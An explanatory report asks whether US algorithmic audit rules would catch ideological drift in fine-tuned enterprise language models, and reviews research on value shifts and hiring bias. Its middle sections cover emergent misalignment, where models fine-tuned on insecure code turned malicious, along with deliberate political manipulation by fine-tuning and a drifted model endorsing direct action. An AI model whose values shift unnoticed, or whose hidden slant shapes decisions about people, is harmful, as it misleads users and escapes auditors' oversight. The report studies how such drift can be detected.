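# Would existing algorithmic audit rules detect ideological drift in customised enterprise AI models?

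## What is ideological drift, and what do algorithmic audits check?

Ideological drift is an unintended change in the political, moral or social positions that an AI model expresses after people modify it. It can arise when a business takes a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write answers to users' prompts) and trains it a little further on its own material. Algorithmic audits check automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a loan. In the United States they grew largely out of civil-rights law, and most compare outcomes across demographic groups.

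An employer might build an AI assistant for its personnel department by buying access to a model and training it on some fifty questions and answers that reflect its HR guidance. Staff would ask the assistant about leave, complaints and appraisals, and recruiters would use it to summarise and rank job applicants' CVs. The fifty examples contain no CVs and no politics outside the workplace. If the training still changed the model's outlook on other subjects, would any check that the law requires of this employer detect the change?

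### Three ways to customise a model

A vendor model is a model as its developer supplies it, and a customised model is one that a customer has changed. The cheapest way to customise is to write instructions into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. Microsoft, which sells access to many models through its cloud service, gives the example of a marketing manager who adds a line asking for product descriptions that stress environmentally friendly ingredients. A second way is retrieval, in which software searches the firm's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Microsoft's example is an HR assistant that answers questions such as whether the staff health plan covers eyeglasses. Both methods can change what the model writes, but they do not change the model itself, so deleting the instruction or the document restores the vendor model's behaviour.

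Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which computes its answers using a very large set of numbers called weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, the firm supplies sample requests with the answers it wants. According to Google Cloud, the process then adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and those answers. It doesn't need many examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* suggests starting with 50 well-crafted ones, though it adds that hundreds or thousands work better, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises at least 100 to 500. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra numbers instead of rewriting all the original weights. The model still uses these extra numbers to compute every answer.

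That is why the effects can spread beyond the task. A model has no separate part for personnel questions. Ordinary supervised training rewards a match with the sample answers and does not penalise changes elsewhere, and many different adjustments could reproduce the employer's fifty answers equally well. Some would amount to "answer HR questions this way". Others would be closer to "write like the sort of person who answers HR questions this way", and that sort of person also has views on taxes and policing. It takes experiments to find out which kind of adjustment a given training run produces. Auditors can read a prompt from top to bottom, but they can't interpret a file of altered weights without special tools, so someone has to put questions to the model.

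Firms accept this opacity because they find fine-tuning worthwhile. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recommends fine-tuning for house style, specialist vocabulary and making a model follow company policies. It reports that task accuracy rose from 70–80% to 88–95%, while prompts shrank from 800–1,200 tokens (the word fragments by which vendors bill) to 200–400.

### Which models firms can still fine-tune

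Vendors do not let customers fine-tune every model, and they are most reluctant with the newest. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists the method only for the older GPT-4.1 family. GPT-4.1 shuts down on January 14, 2027, along with the customised models that firms have built on it. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one of Anthropic's Claude models that customers can tune on Amazon's cloud service, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024.

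Google is the main exception. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from November 20, 2026, although that month's launch entries for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon do not mention tuning. Google also offers preference tuning, which teaches a model which of several answers people prefer (Google Cloud, *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning*). In reinforcement fine-tuning, which Google offers too, a grader scores the model's own attempts and training favours the high-scoring ones (Google Cloud, *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*). Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only.

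Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are easier to obtain. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several versions of Gemma 4, and Microsoft lists models from the Llama and Qwen families. A firm with suitable hardware can also train such a model in-house, where no vendor sees the data or the result. So at the end of 2026, drift through fine-tuning is mainly a risk for mid-sized, older and open-weight models, and much less of one for the flagships. Older models can still be in use. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that when Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o for existing customers, hundreds of them had already run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

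### Drift and the house view

An employer that fine-tunes a model on its HR guidance wants the model's answers to change. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, built such a training set from 50 workplace questions, with answers in the polished voice of an HR consultant. One question is what it means that women leave the company at higher rates. The sample answer treats this as an urgent systemic problem and recommends a pay audit and an analysis of promotion speed by gender. Another answer urges caution about a five-day office mandate because it would burden carers and disabled staff. A company may reasonably hold these positions, and one with the opposite positions could write an equally respectable set.

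When the customised model repeats such answers to staff, it is working as the employer intended. Drift occurs when the same model also takes a new line on subjects the employer never asked it to change, such as criminal justice or environmental regulation. Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation and found it after training on this HR set.

The line between the two is not always clear. The set includes a question about a colleague's pronouns, and an employer that trains on it could foresee that answers to other questions about gender might change too. Whether a change counts as drift depends partly on what the firm intended, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Firms can measure drift more easily if they write down, before training, the subjects on which they mean to change the model's answers.

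Drift is measured against the vendor's model, not against political neutrality. Graham and colleagues note from earlier research that language models typically lean left when developers release them. If fine-tuning moves such a model's positions on unrelated subjects towards the centre, the model has drifted, just as it would have if they had moved outwards. The term covers only the positions a model expresses. A change in our employer's CV rankings may be a consequence of drift, but it needs separate evidence, because a model could change its opinions on sentencing and still rank accountants exactly as before.

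### What discrimination law compares

American employment law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, called protected characteristics. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 names race, color, sex, national origin and religion (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*), and other federal statutes add age and disability. Political opinion is not a federally protected characteristic in private employment.

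The law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer tells its model to rank men above women, or women above men. It normally requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to a ranking that no person chose. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent and covers neutral-looking practices that harm one protected group much more than another. The employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and applicants can respond that a less harmful alternative would have worked as well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, reduces the test for any screening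 device to one question: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

To spot a disparate impact, an analyst usually begins with selection rates. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply to our employer, and the model's ranking sends 60 of the men and 33 of the women to interview. The men's selection rate is 60/200, or 30%. The women's is 33/150, or 22%. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

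22% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.73

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. Three more interviews for women would have brought the figure to exactly 0.8. The rule is a rough screen. In a small sample, a few decisions can move the ratio above or below 0.8, and a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself prove a violation.

The calculation uses only four counts, so the ratio would still be 0.73 if 33 other women had been chosen for quite different reasons.

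The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978 and the Trump administration is now dismantling. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed them from its own hiring regulations, which has limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reported. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the proposal as already with the White House for review. Rescinding the Guidelines does not repeal the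 ban on disparate impact, which Congress wrote into statute. Other rules also use the four-fifths rule's arithmetic, including those for New York City's hiring audits.

### Outcome audits and value tests

An outcome audit compares a system's decisions across groups of people. The impact ratio is the standard example. The audit requires a record of who was selected and some knowledge of each person's group. It does not require the vendor model, because it compares men with women, or racial groups with each other, under the same system.

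A value test compares the model with its former self. The procedure that Graham and colleagues use is easy to follow. They put the same questions to the vendor model and to the customised model, several times each, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A second AI model, acting as judge, places every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposed positions. For each question, the shift is then

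shift = average score of the customised model − average score of the vendor model

and averaging the shifts over all the questions on one subject gives the movement on that subject. If answers on policing averaged 0.50 before training and 0.65 after, the shift is 0.15 towards whichever pole the testers labelled 1.

A value test can also measure how a model treats other people's viewpoints, which is closer to what our employer does with CVs. The tester makes two copies of a CV that differ only in one viewpoint cue, a detail that suggests the applicant's politics or beliefs. For example, one copy might mention volunteering for a gun-rights group and the other for a gun-control group. The tester then runs both copies through both models. If the vendor model scores the copies alike and the customised model does not, fine-tuning has changed how the model treats viewpoints.

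Neither test can replace the other. A tool may fail an outcome audit without having drifted if the vendor model already ranked women lower. It may also drift a long way without changing any impact ratio. The value test requires a baseline, and Microsoft warns its customers that without one, it is hard to detect what fine-tuning has made worse. Microsoft is referring to task performance, but a firm that has saved the vendor model's answers for that purpose already has part of what a value test needs.

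### Who is in the chain, and what a rule would need

Several companies may stand between a model's developer and a job applicant. The model vendor develops the vendor model and sells access to it. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, for instance, refers to supplying "downstream providers" on set terms of use. A tool vendor builds a product on the model, such as a CV screener, and sells it to employers or lenders. The deploying firm uses the system on applicants, customers or staff. Cloud companies can blur these roles because they host and tune models that others developed.

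In the running example, the employer fine-tunes the model itself, so it knows what the training set contains and can keep a baseline. If a vendor instead trains a screener on its own idea of good HR practice and sells it to hundreds of employers, none of them will have seen the fifty training examples or have access to the model as it was before fine-tuning. Applicants would face the same drift, but the employers, who have legal duties towards them, might have no way to detect it.

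For a rule to catch drift, wherever in the chain it arises, three things must hold:

1. The rule covers the system.
2. Its test measures something that drift alters.
3. Someone runs the test after the change.

Drift in our employer's model could go undetected at any of the three. A rule about hiring tools may cover the CV ranking but not the assistant that answers staff questions, though both run on the same weights. An audit of the ranking may measure differences between men and women when the change affects gun-rights volunteers. Timing is the easiest to overlook. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune an already fine-tuned model as often as they like, so an employer could pass an audit in January, fine-tune the model on a new batch of HR answers in March, and rank applicants for the rest of the year with a model that no auditor has examined.

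## Does ordinary fine-tuning change a model's values?

Fine-tuning on a few dozen respectable answers can shift a model's political leaning on subjects the answers never mention, if the answers share a slant. Even-handed answers shifted it much less, and hardly at all in one set of practical business questions. So the risk to a firm depends heavily on what its own material implies, and probably also on the training method and the model.

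The first experiments, in 2024, used openly political material. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on partisan answers about one topic and found that the models leaned the same way on unrelated topics. GPT-3.5 was the more capable model and shifted more easily. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, used posts from Truth Social and left-leaning Reddit forums to build training data that moved two open-weight models to the right or the left. Both teams were trying to change the models' politics. An employer that fine-tunes a model on fifty HR questions is not, and its training answers contain nothing that a moderator would flag, so these results left open whether ordinary customisation has the same effect.

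### Training sets that look harmless

Graham and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, using training sets of 50 to 200 questions with answers. Their most controlled sets use 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. A Claude model wrote three answers to each question in dry academic prose. One leans right and stresses efficiency and the costs of intervention, one leans left and stresses market failure and inequality, and one weighs both sides. The model was told to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics. Because the three sets share questions and style, any difference between the models trained on them most likely comes from the answers' political stance.

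Some of the other sets are closer to company work. One has sixty-two business questions, again in three versions, on matters such as whether to fund an acquisition with bonds or a bank loan. Another has fifty sales answers that promote dietary supplements. Others are further from politics. One has a hundred short exchanges about music, in which one version of the answers favours country and the other favours pop and hip-hop. A food-safety set comes in a scientific version, a pseudoscientific version, and a version that gives correct facts in the tone of a wellness magazine.

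The HR set from the running example has fifty entries. In one, a manager reports that some older team members object to a colleague's "they/them" pronouns as bad grammar. The sample answer advises the manager to thank them for raising it, then explain that using the right pronouns is a basic matter of respect. It adds that singular "they" is centuries old, that repeated misgendering after a correction can amount to harassment, and that some reading on inclusive language might help. Many HR departments would approve that answer. But although the set is ordinary in tone and length, its content is slanted, because the answers consistently explain individual problems as systemic ones and put the affected employee's perspective first.

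Every training set passed OpenAI's moderation screening, and the training followed OpenAI's guidance for customers. Someone could use the same method to slant a model deliberately. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tuned three models to five distinct positions between the progressive left and the conservative right.

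### How far the positions moved

After training, the team ran its value test on ten subjects, including criminal justice, the environment, education and cultural taste, and on eight everyday categories such as food and leisure. GPT-4.1 was the judge, scoring 0 for right and 1 for left, so a positive shift from the vendor model is a move to the left. The team defines breadth as the range of subjects on which the average shift differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

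| Training set | Examples | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Business questions, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Business questions, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| HR guidance | 50 | +0.152 |

The vendor model starts at about 0.58 on these subjects, a little left of the midpoint. HR training moves it to roughly 0.73, and right-leaning economics training moves it to just under 0.40. The third decimal place means little, since the paper's other tables put both economics models at 0.20 over the ten subjects. The HR set produced 90% as large a shift as the left-leaning economics set, with a quarter of the examples.

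Both economics models moved on all ten subjects. The right-leaning one moved furthest on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). The model trained to favour country music moved 0.30 to the right on criminal justice, although its training data mentions no policy. Scores on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, so the training did not push every score in one direction.

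The balanced economics answers also moved the model to the right, by about 0.05 on average and by 0.11 on criminal justice. This is probably because the vendor model starts left of centre and balanced material pulls it towards the middle. An employer that carefully balances its training answers could therefore still cause drift. The balanced business set, however, moved the average by only 0.01, with a statistically clear shift on just one subject in ten. This is the paper's most reassuring result, because that set is the closest in the experiment to plain company material without a slant.

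Averages can hide the most extreme answers, so the team also wrote 85 prompts meant to draw out hard-left views and 85 meant to draw out hard-right ones, and scored the replies for extremity from 0 to 1. The HR model's score rose from 0.11 to 0.33 on the hard-left prompts, and one of its replies endorsed disruption and direct action against fascist organising. Its score on the hard-right prompts barely changed. The right-leaning business model, which was trained on topics like portfolio allocation and pricing, rose from 0.09 to 0.39 on the hard-right prompts.

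The food-safety models show that the effect extends beyond politics, although less clearly. Graham and colleagues scored them on a scale from scientific to credulous. The wellness-magazine version, whose facts are all correct, moved answers about health by 0.48 towards the credulous end and answers about hiring by 0.46, where the shift was towards trusting one's intuition. But answers to the control questions about hobbies moved by 0.27 on the same scale, so a good part of this is a general change of tone. The change could still matter to users. When people described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, this version scored 0.58 for pushing back, compared with 0.74 for the vendor model.

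### How much weight the numbers can bear

GPT-4.1 scored models fine-tuned from itself, which could have biased the results, so Graham and colleagues had three other models re-score the economics answers. Each new judge's scores matched the direction of at least 117 of the 121 shifts that were statistically clear under the original judge. The size of the shifts varied more between judges. For left-leaning economics, the shift was 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.24 with GPT-4o, so the scores are weak evidence of whether left or right training has the larger effect.

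A second check, which needs no judge, has the model choose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to each of 159 questions and reply with a single letter. The vendor model favoured whichever option came first, and right-leaning training strengthened that habit, so the team ran every question in both orders and averaged the results. The vendor model chose the left-coded answer 70% of the time, the left-leaning economics model 86%, the balanced one 59% and the right-leaning one 42%. On criminal justice questions, right-leaning training cut the left-coded share from 96% to 51%.

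The third check compares a model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans on OpinionsQA, a collection of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. How well such questionnaires capture a model's positions is disputed. The vendor model was closer to Democrats by 0.047. Right-leaning economics training reduced this gap to 0.008, and left-leaning training increased it to 0.072. The effect varied by topic, with the two economics models differing by 0.24 on a 2020 survey about guns but hardly at all on race or automation.

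A firm that checked its customised model for lost ability would not notice these changes. On GSM8K, a standard set of school-level maths problems, the vendor model scored 94.6% and the HR model 94.9%. Only the model trained on pseudoscience lost more than a percentage point.

These checks covered the economics models and, in part, the music models. The HR result is the closest to our employer's case, but it has less evidence behind it. One author wrote the HR training set in conversations with Claude, and there is no HR set with the opposite slant for comparison. The scoring is also a problem, because the judge's instructions list an emphasis on systemic explanations as a sign of the left, and the HR answers teach the model to explain things that way. Some of the 0.152 shift may therefore reflect a style of explanation that spread to other subjects, rather than a change in what the model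 would recommend. A forced-choice test is less exposed to this problem. The team ran one on an HR-trained version of Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and its left-coded choices rose from 39% to 46%, which suggests a real but modest change of position.

Gemma-3 generally moved less. On the judge's scale, it shifted by +0.09 for left-leaning economics, −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.05 for HR. The balanced economics set moved it further right (−0.06) than the right-leaning set did, which would be unexpected if the slant of the data determined the size of the drift. Gemma may be more resistant to drift than GPT-4.1, or the team may have trained it more lightly. They used low-rank adaptation with their own settings, and the drift grew when they increased the number of trainable parameters or trained for longer.

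The paper acknowledges other limits. The subjects were chosen by hand, so the test would miss drift on any subject that nobody thought to include. The study used only supervised fine-tuning, and only on models that do not reason step by step before answering. Each customised model also appears to come from a single training run. The published margins of error cover the choice of questions, but not how much a second run on the same fifty examples would differ from the first.

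### Beliefs that move in no clear direction

An experiment with even less political content gave a messier result. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on about a hundred repetitions of one question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One version learned to name teams from coastal US states and the other to name teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Both were then asked to rate their support for nine political causes and institutions from 0 to 9.

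Both models changed in much the same way. The vendor model had put over 95% probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions, but after training the ratings spread out. Both trained models sometimes rated gay marriage 1, where the vendor model had rated it 9, and often rated the immigration agency ICE 0 instead of 5. Both became more favourable to gun rights and also to abortion, so the two changes would partly cancel out on a single left–right scale.

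When Terry asked the models to explain their unusual ratings, some replies defended the ratings, some gave another number as the intended one, and some were nonsense ("Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection"). Terry suggests that the training may have damaged the models' coherence. Another possible explanation is that the training simply taught them to state opinions, since the vendor model usually responds that it has none. The experiment had no third group trained on opinion-free material, such as capital cities, which might have helped distinguish between these explanations.

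The conflict with the GPT-4.1 results is smaller than it looks, because each economics answer is a long paragraph that expresses a worldview, whereas a team name expresses very little. The sports experiment also shows that a model can become less predictable without moving to either side, a kind of drift that an average would miss. For our employer, that could mean a staff assistant that gives different people different answers to the same question.

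### Which kinds of training change values most

Developers first train a chat model on raw text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to answer questions, and then usually apply preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through the last two stages. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

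Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, in its early stages. When one Llama-3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive when trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Neither dataset is meant to teach values, but 72% of the relevant WildChat samples the team classified were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive, so the models had picked up the stance of their data along with the skill.

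Preference training on two popular datasets generally changed much less, although on climate change two of the three preference methods raised support by 20 and 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style and rarely in stance. When the team built pairs that did differ in stance, direct preference optimisation, a common method, raised support on immigration by 53 points, while another method hardly moved it. So preference tuning might cause little drift when a firm uses it to teach its house style, but a lot if its staff consistently prefer answers with a certain outlook.

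These experiments started from models that had not yet been trained to hold a conversation. A firm starts from a finished vendor model whose behaviour is already established, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The experiments still suggest that supervised fine-tuning, the method firms use most, is an efficient way to change a model's values.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's values without adding new ones. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on compassion for animals, then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpful answers and another on 5,000 coding examples. On a test of concern for animals, the score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after the helpfulness data. It rose to 65.2% after the coding data, but that change was not statistically significant. Their explanation is that general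 conversation uses the same parts of the model as moral judgement, while coding largely doesn't. If that is right, fine-tuning an HR assistant is riskier than fine-tuning a coding assistant, even on neutral material.

The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from a single small model and the helpfulness data is known to contain errors and badly written answers. The score on the test's control questions also dropped, from 56% to 22%, which suggests the model got worse in general and not only less compassionate. Results on a broader test of moral reasoning are unstable. On English questions, the coding model led by 25.5 points in one run and by 2.8 points in another. Seawell and colleagues did find the same ordering with reinforcement learning on a different helpfulness dataset, but there the coding data also lowered the score, to about half its original level.

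### Why lessons in economics might change views on policing

The leading explanation is that the model adopts the persona of someone who would have written the sample answers. Opinions tend to cluster in the text a language model learns from. For example, people who write in favour of low capital taxes also tend to share views on crime and the environment. A model that learns to sound like a free-market economist may take on those other views too.

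The main support for this idea comes from research on a more dramatic effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure computer code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control they also ran. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so that it no longer implied a malicious author.

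Researchers have since looked for such personas inside models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that separates the activity into patterns, or features. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misbehaviour more strongly than any other, and its strength predicted whether a model would misbehave. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a similar structure in a model before any fine-tuning. Suppressing it throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the model before fine-tuning produced misbehaviour at rates of up to 45.4%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can activate a persona the model already contains.

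However, that evidence is about villainous characters, and an HR consultant is not one. The support is more circumstantial for political drift. Graham and colleagues noticed that a model trained on a snobbish professor's opinions about classical music took right-wing positions on transgender people but moved slightly left on the environment. One can imagine a person with that combination of views, but a simple shift to the left or right would not produce it. They treat this as an observation and say the cause of the drift is still unknown.

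In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four open-weight models on one political topic at a time. They then looked for neurons, the small units that make up a model, whose activity differed between the two versions. About 4% differed on all six topics. When the team copied the activity of these "general political neurons" from a right-leaning version into the vendor model, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the neurons specific to one topic mainly affected that topic. These results fit the persona explanation but don't prove it, because the training data was openly partisan and a shared set of neurons for politics need not amount to a character.

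The sports result is harder to explain this way. If a model inferred a typical fan from a list of southern football teams, it should have moved to the right, but it didn't. Perhaps a team name alone reveals too little about who wrote it. If so, drift should depend on how much a training answer reveals about its likely author, which none of these experiments measured directly.

The form of the material may matter too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned models on web documents about villains and domination that matched the harmful personas. The documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Human authorship alone does not seem to protect a model. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on question-and-answer pages that think tanks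 had published, with no machine-written text, and the model moved by 0.07 to the right or 0.11 to the left, depending on the think tanks. Those pages are openly political, so the result is weak evidence on whether the effects of fine-tuning spread beyond the subject of the training material. Still, the two results together suggest that an employer takes a greater risk by turning its HR handbook into questions and answers for training than by training on the handbook as it stands.

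### Diluting the slant and previewing the drift

A simple remedy is to mix the firm's examples with neutral ones. Graham and colleagues added 200 generic answers about programming and everyday tasks to the 200 economics answers and trained again. For right-leaning economics, the average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.02, and only the environment and science still showed a clear change. For left-leaning economics, the shift only halved, from +0.20 to +0.10, and was still clear on all ten subjects. Graham and colleagues suspect this is because dilution works better when the training examples slant against the vendor model's own lean. The HR set leans left, so our employer should expect the weaker protection, although the team did not test mixing on that set.

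Other remedies work on the model itself. Zhang and colleagues froze the general political neurons during training, so that only the rest of the model could change. On one Llama model, this lowered their average score for unwanted movement on other topics from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. The benefit ranged from a halving of the score after training on crime to almost nothing after training on science. Freezing neurons also requires access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. Wang and colleagues found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in models with emergent misalignment. It is an open question whether this would also undo political drift, and the answer would depend on what counts as harmless.

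A firm can also look for drift before it trains anything. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few sample questions and answers into the prompt for the model to imitate. Graham and colleagues gave the vendor model five examples from a training set, told it to keep the same style and values on all topics, and then ran the usual test. They call the difference from the fine-tuned model amplification:

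amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after prompting

On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did (−0.21 against −0.26 for the right-leaning set). On other subjects, prompting predicted the effect of fine-tuning well for left-leaning examples but poorly for right-leaning ones. With left-leaning examples, prompting moved answers on criminal justice by +0.19 and fine-tuning by +0.18, so amplification was close to zero. With right-leaning examples, prompting moved the same answers 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved them 0.31 to the right, an amplification of −0.42.

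Few-shot prompting is an easy way to get an early warning of drift, for example if five HR answers in a prompt change what the model writes about policing. But fine-tuning may still cause drift when prompting doesn't, so the paper's results don't fully support its description of prompting as a guide to the direction of drift. The gap between the effects of prompting and fine-tuning was widest for the kinds of output that a vendor's safety training normally suppresses, which are the ones a firm would most want to know about in advance.

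### Which models the evidence covers

All the political experiments described here used models from 2025 or earlier. Many of the models that firms can still fine-tune are also old, so this is less of a weakness than it would be elsewhere in AI, but a firm that tunes Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemma 4 today has to extrapolate from these results.

The results offer little evidence that more capable models resist drift better. GPT-3.5 drifted more than Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4.1 drifted more than Gemma-3 12B, although the training methods differed in at least the second comparison. A larger gap is that Graham and colleagues tested neither reasoning models nor reinforcement fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in reasoning models through reinforcement learning, so a firm has no good reason to assume that either one prevents drift.

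## Do changed values change decisions about people?

Changed values can change a model's decisions about people, but the effect varies with the task, and nobody appears to have traced it from fine-tuning to a hiring or lending outcome. Most experiments either vary the applicant and keep the model the same, or use a prompt to give the model a temporary political persona. Only a few retrain a model and then use it to judge people, as our employer does.

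Suppose the HR training has moved our employer's model to the left on criminal justice and the environment. That could affect people by three routes. On the demographic route, the model ranks people differently by sex or race. On the viewpoint route, it treats the gun-rights volunteer differently from the gun-control volunteer. On the advice route, the rankings stay the same and only the text changes, such as what the assistant tells an employee about a grievance or how a lender's chatbot explains a refusal.

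Outcome audits are designed to detect the demographic route. They could in principle also detect the viewpoint route, because beliefs are not spread evenly across groups, but the effect on group selection rates would usually be small. Suppose 4% of male applicants and 2% of female applicants mention gun-rights volunteering, and every applicant starts with a 30% chance of an interview. If drift halves that chance for the volunteers, the selection rate falls to 29.4% for men and 29.7% for women, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points.

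### Race, sex and the model's outlook

Evidence from vendors' own training suggests that changing a model's values can change how it treats different groups. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models from three years of releases on 24,024 paired job postings each, using matched CVs whose names suggested different races or sexes. The bias changed direction between the 2023 and 2024 generations. Gao and colleagues consider this consistent with changes in post-training, the stage at which a vendor teaches a model how to behave. They also found that models which favour White-coded names tend to favour male-coded ones. A general outlook could explain both biases, but so could vendors correcting both at once. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White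 candidates, and they suspect the cause is the part of post-training meant to correct bias.

Model generations differ in more than their values, so these comparisons can't isolate the cause. A vendor's post-training is also a far bigger intervention than fifty HR answers.

In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues changed the politics of small language models directly by training them further on partisan text, then used them as classifiers. The training made the models worse at tasks such as detecting misinformation, according to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Left-trained models were better at recognising hate speech against minorities, while right-trained models were better at recognising hate speech against men and white people. The models are long obsolete, but the experiment is one of the few to test how political training affects performance on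 a practical task.

Later researchers have mostly used personas, which need only a prompt. Their results conflict even on similar tasks. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that politically extreme personas hardly changed a model's overall accuracy, but that personas of different leanings differed in how readily they labelled content harmful. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) reports that political personas had minimal effect on detecting hate speech in material combining images and text, even when the prompts stressed the personas' politics.

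Personas had a much larger effect in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), GPT-4o tended to favour people of higher social status when given a conservative persona and people of lower status when given a progressive one. Real people's choices in these dilemmas vary little with their politics, so the model's personas were closer to caricatures than to typical conservatives or progressives. Fine-tuning might have a subtler effect, and an employer would find it harder to notice because the change would not appear in the prompt.

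### What happens in hiring and lending tasks

The size and even the direction of a demographic gap depend heavily on what the model is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 CVs and made twelve versions of each, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions described the same career and qualifications and differed only in names, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. Five models estimated a salary for each version, and the estimates for male versions were higher for every model, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

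Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, found a bias in the opposite direction when models had to choose between two people. Twenty models picked one person from each of about 24,000 pairs, in scenarios that included job promotions and mortgage applications. Rozado ran each pair twice, swapping the genders, so qualifications could not explain the result. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When the choice was unwelcome, such as a layoff or an eviction, they picked men 51.3% of the time, close to even. Most models showed no significant ethnic gap in the favourable scenarios.

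Lending results conflict in the same way. The tilt towards women was statistically significant in Rozado's mortgage scenario, but *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants, and did so more than the human participants. If two reasonable ways of posing a question produce opposite gender gaps in vendor models, drift could easily show up in one task and not another.

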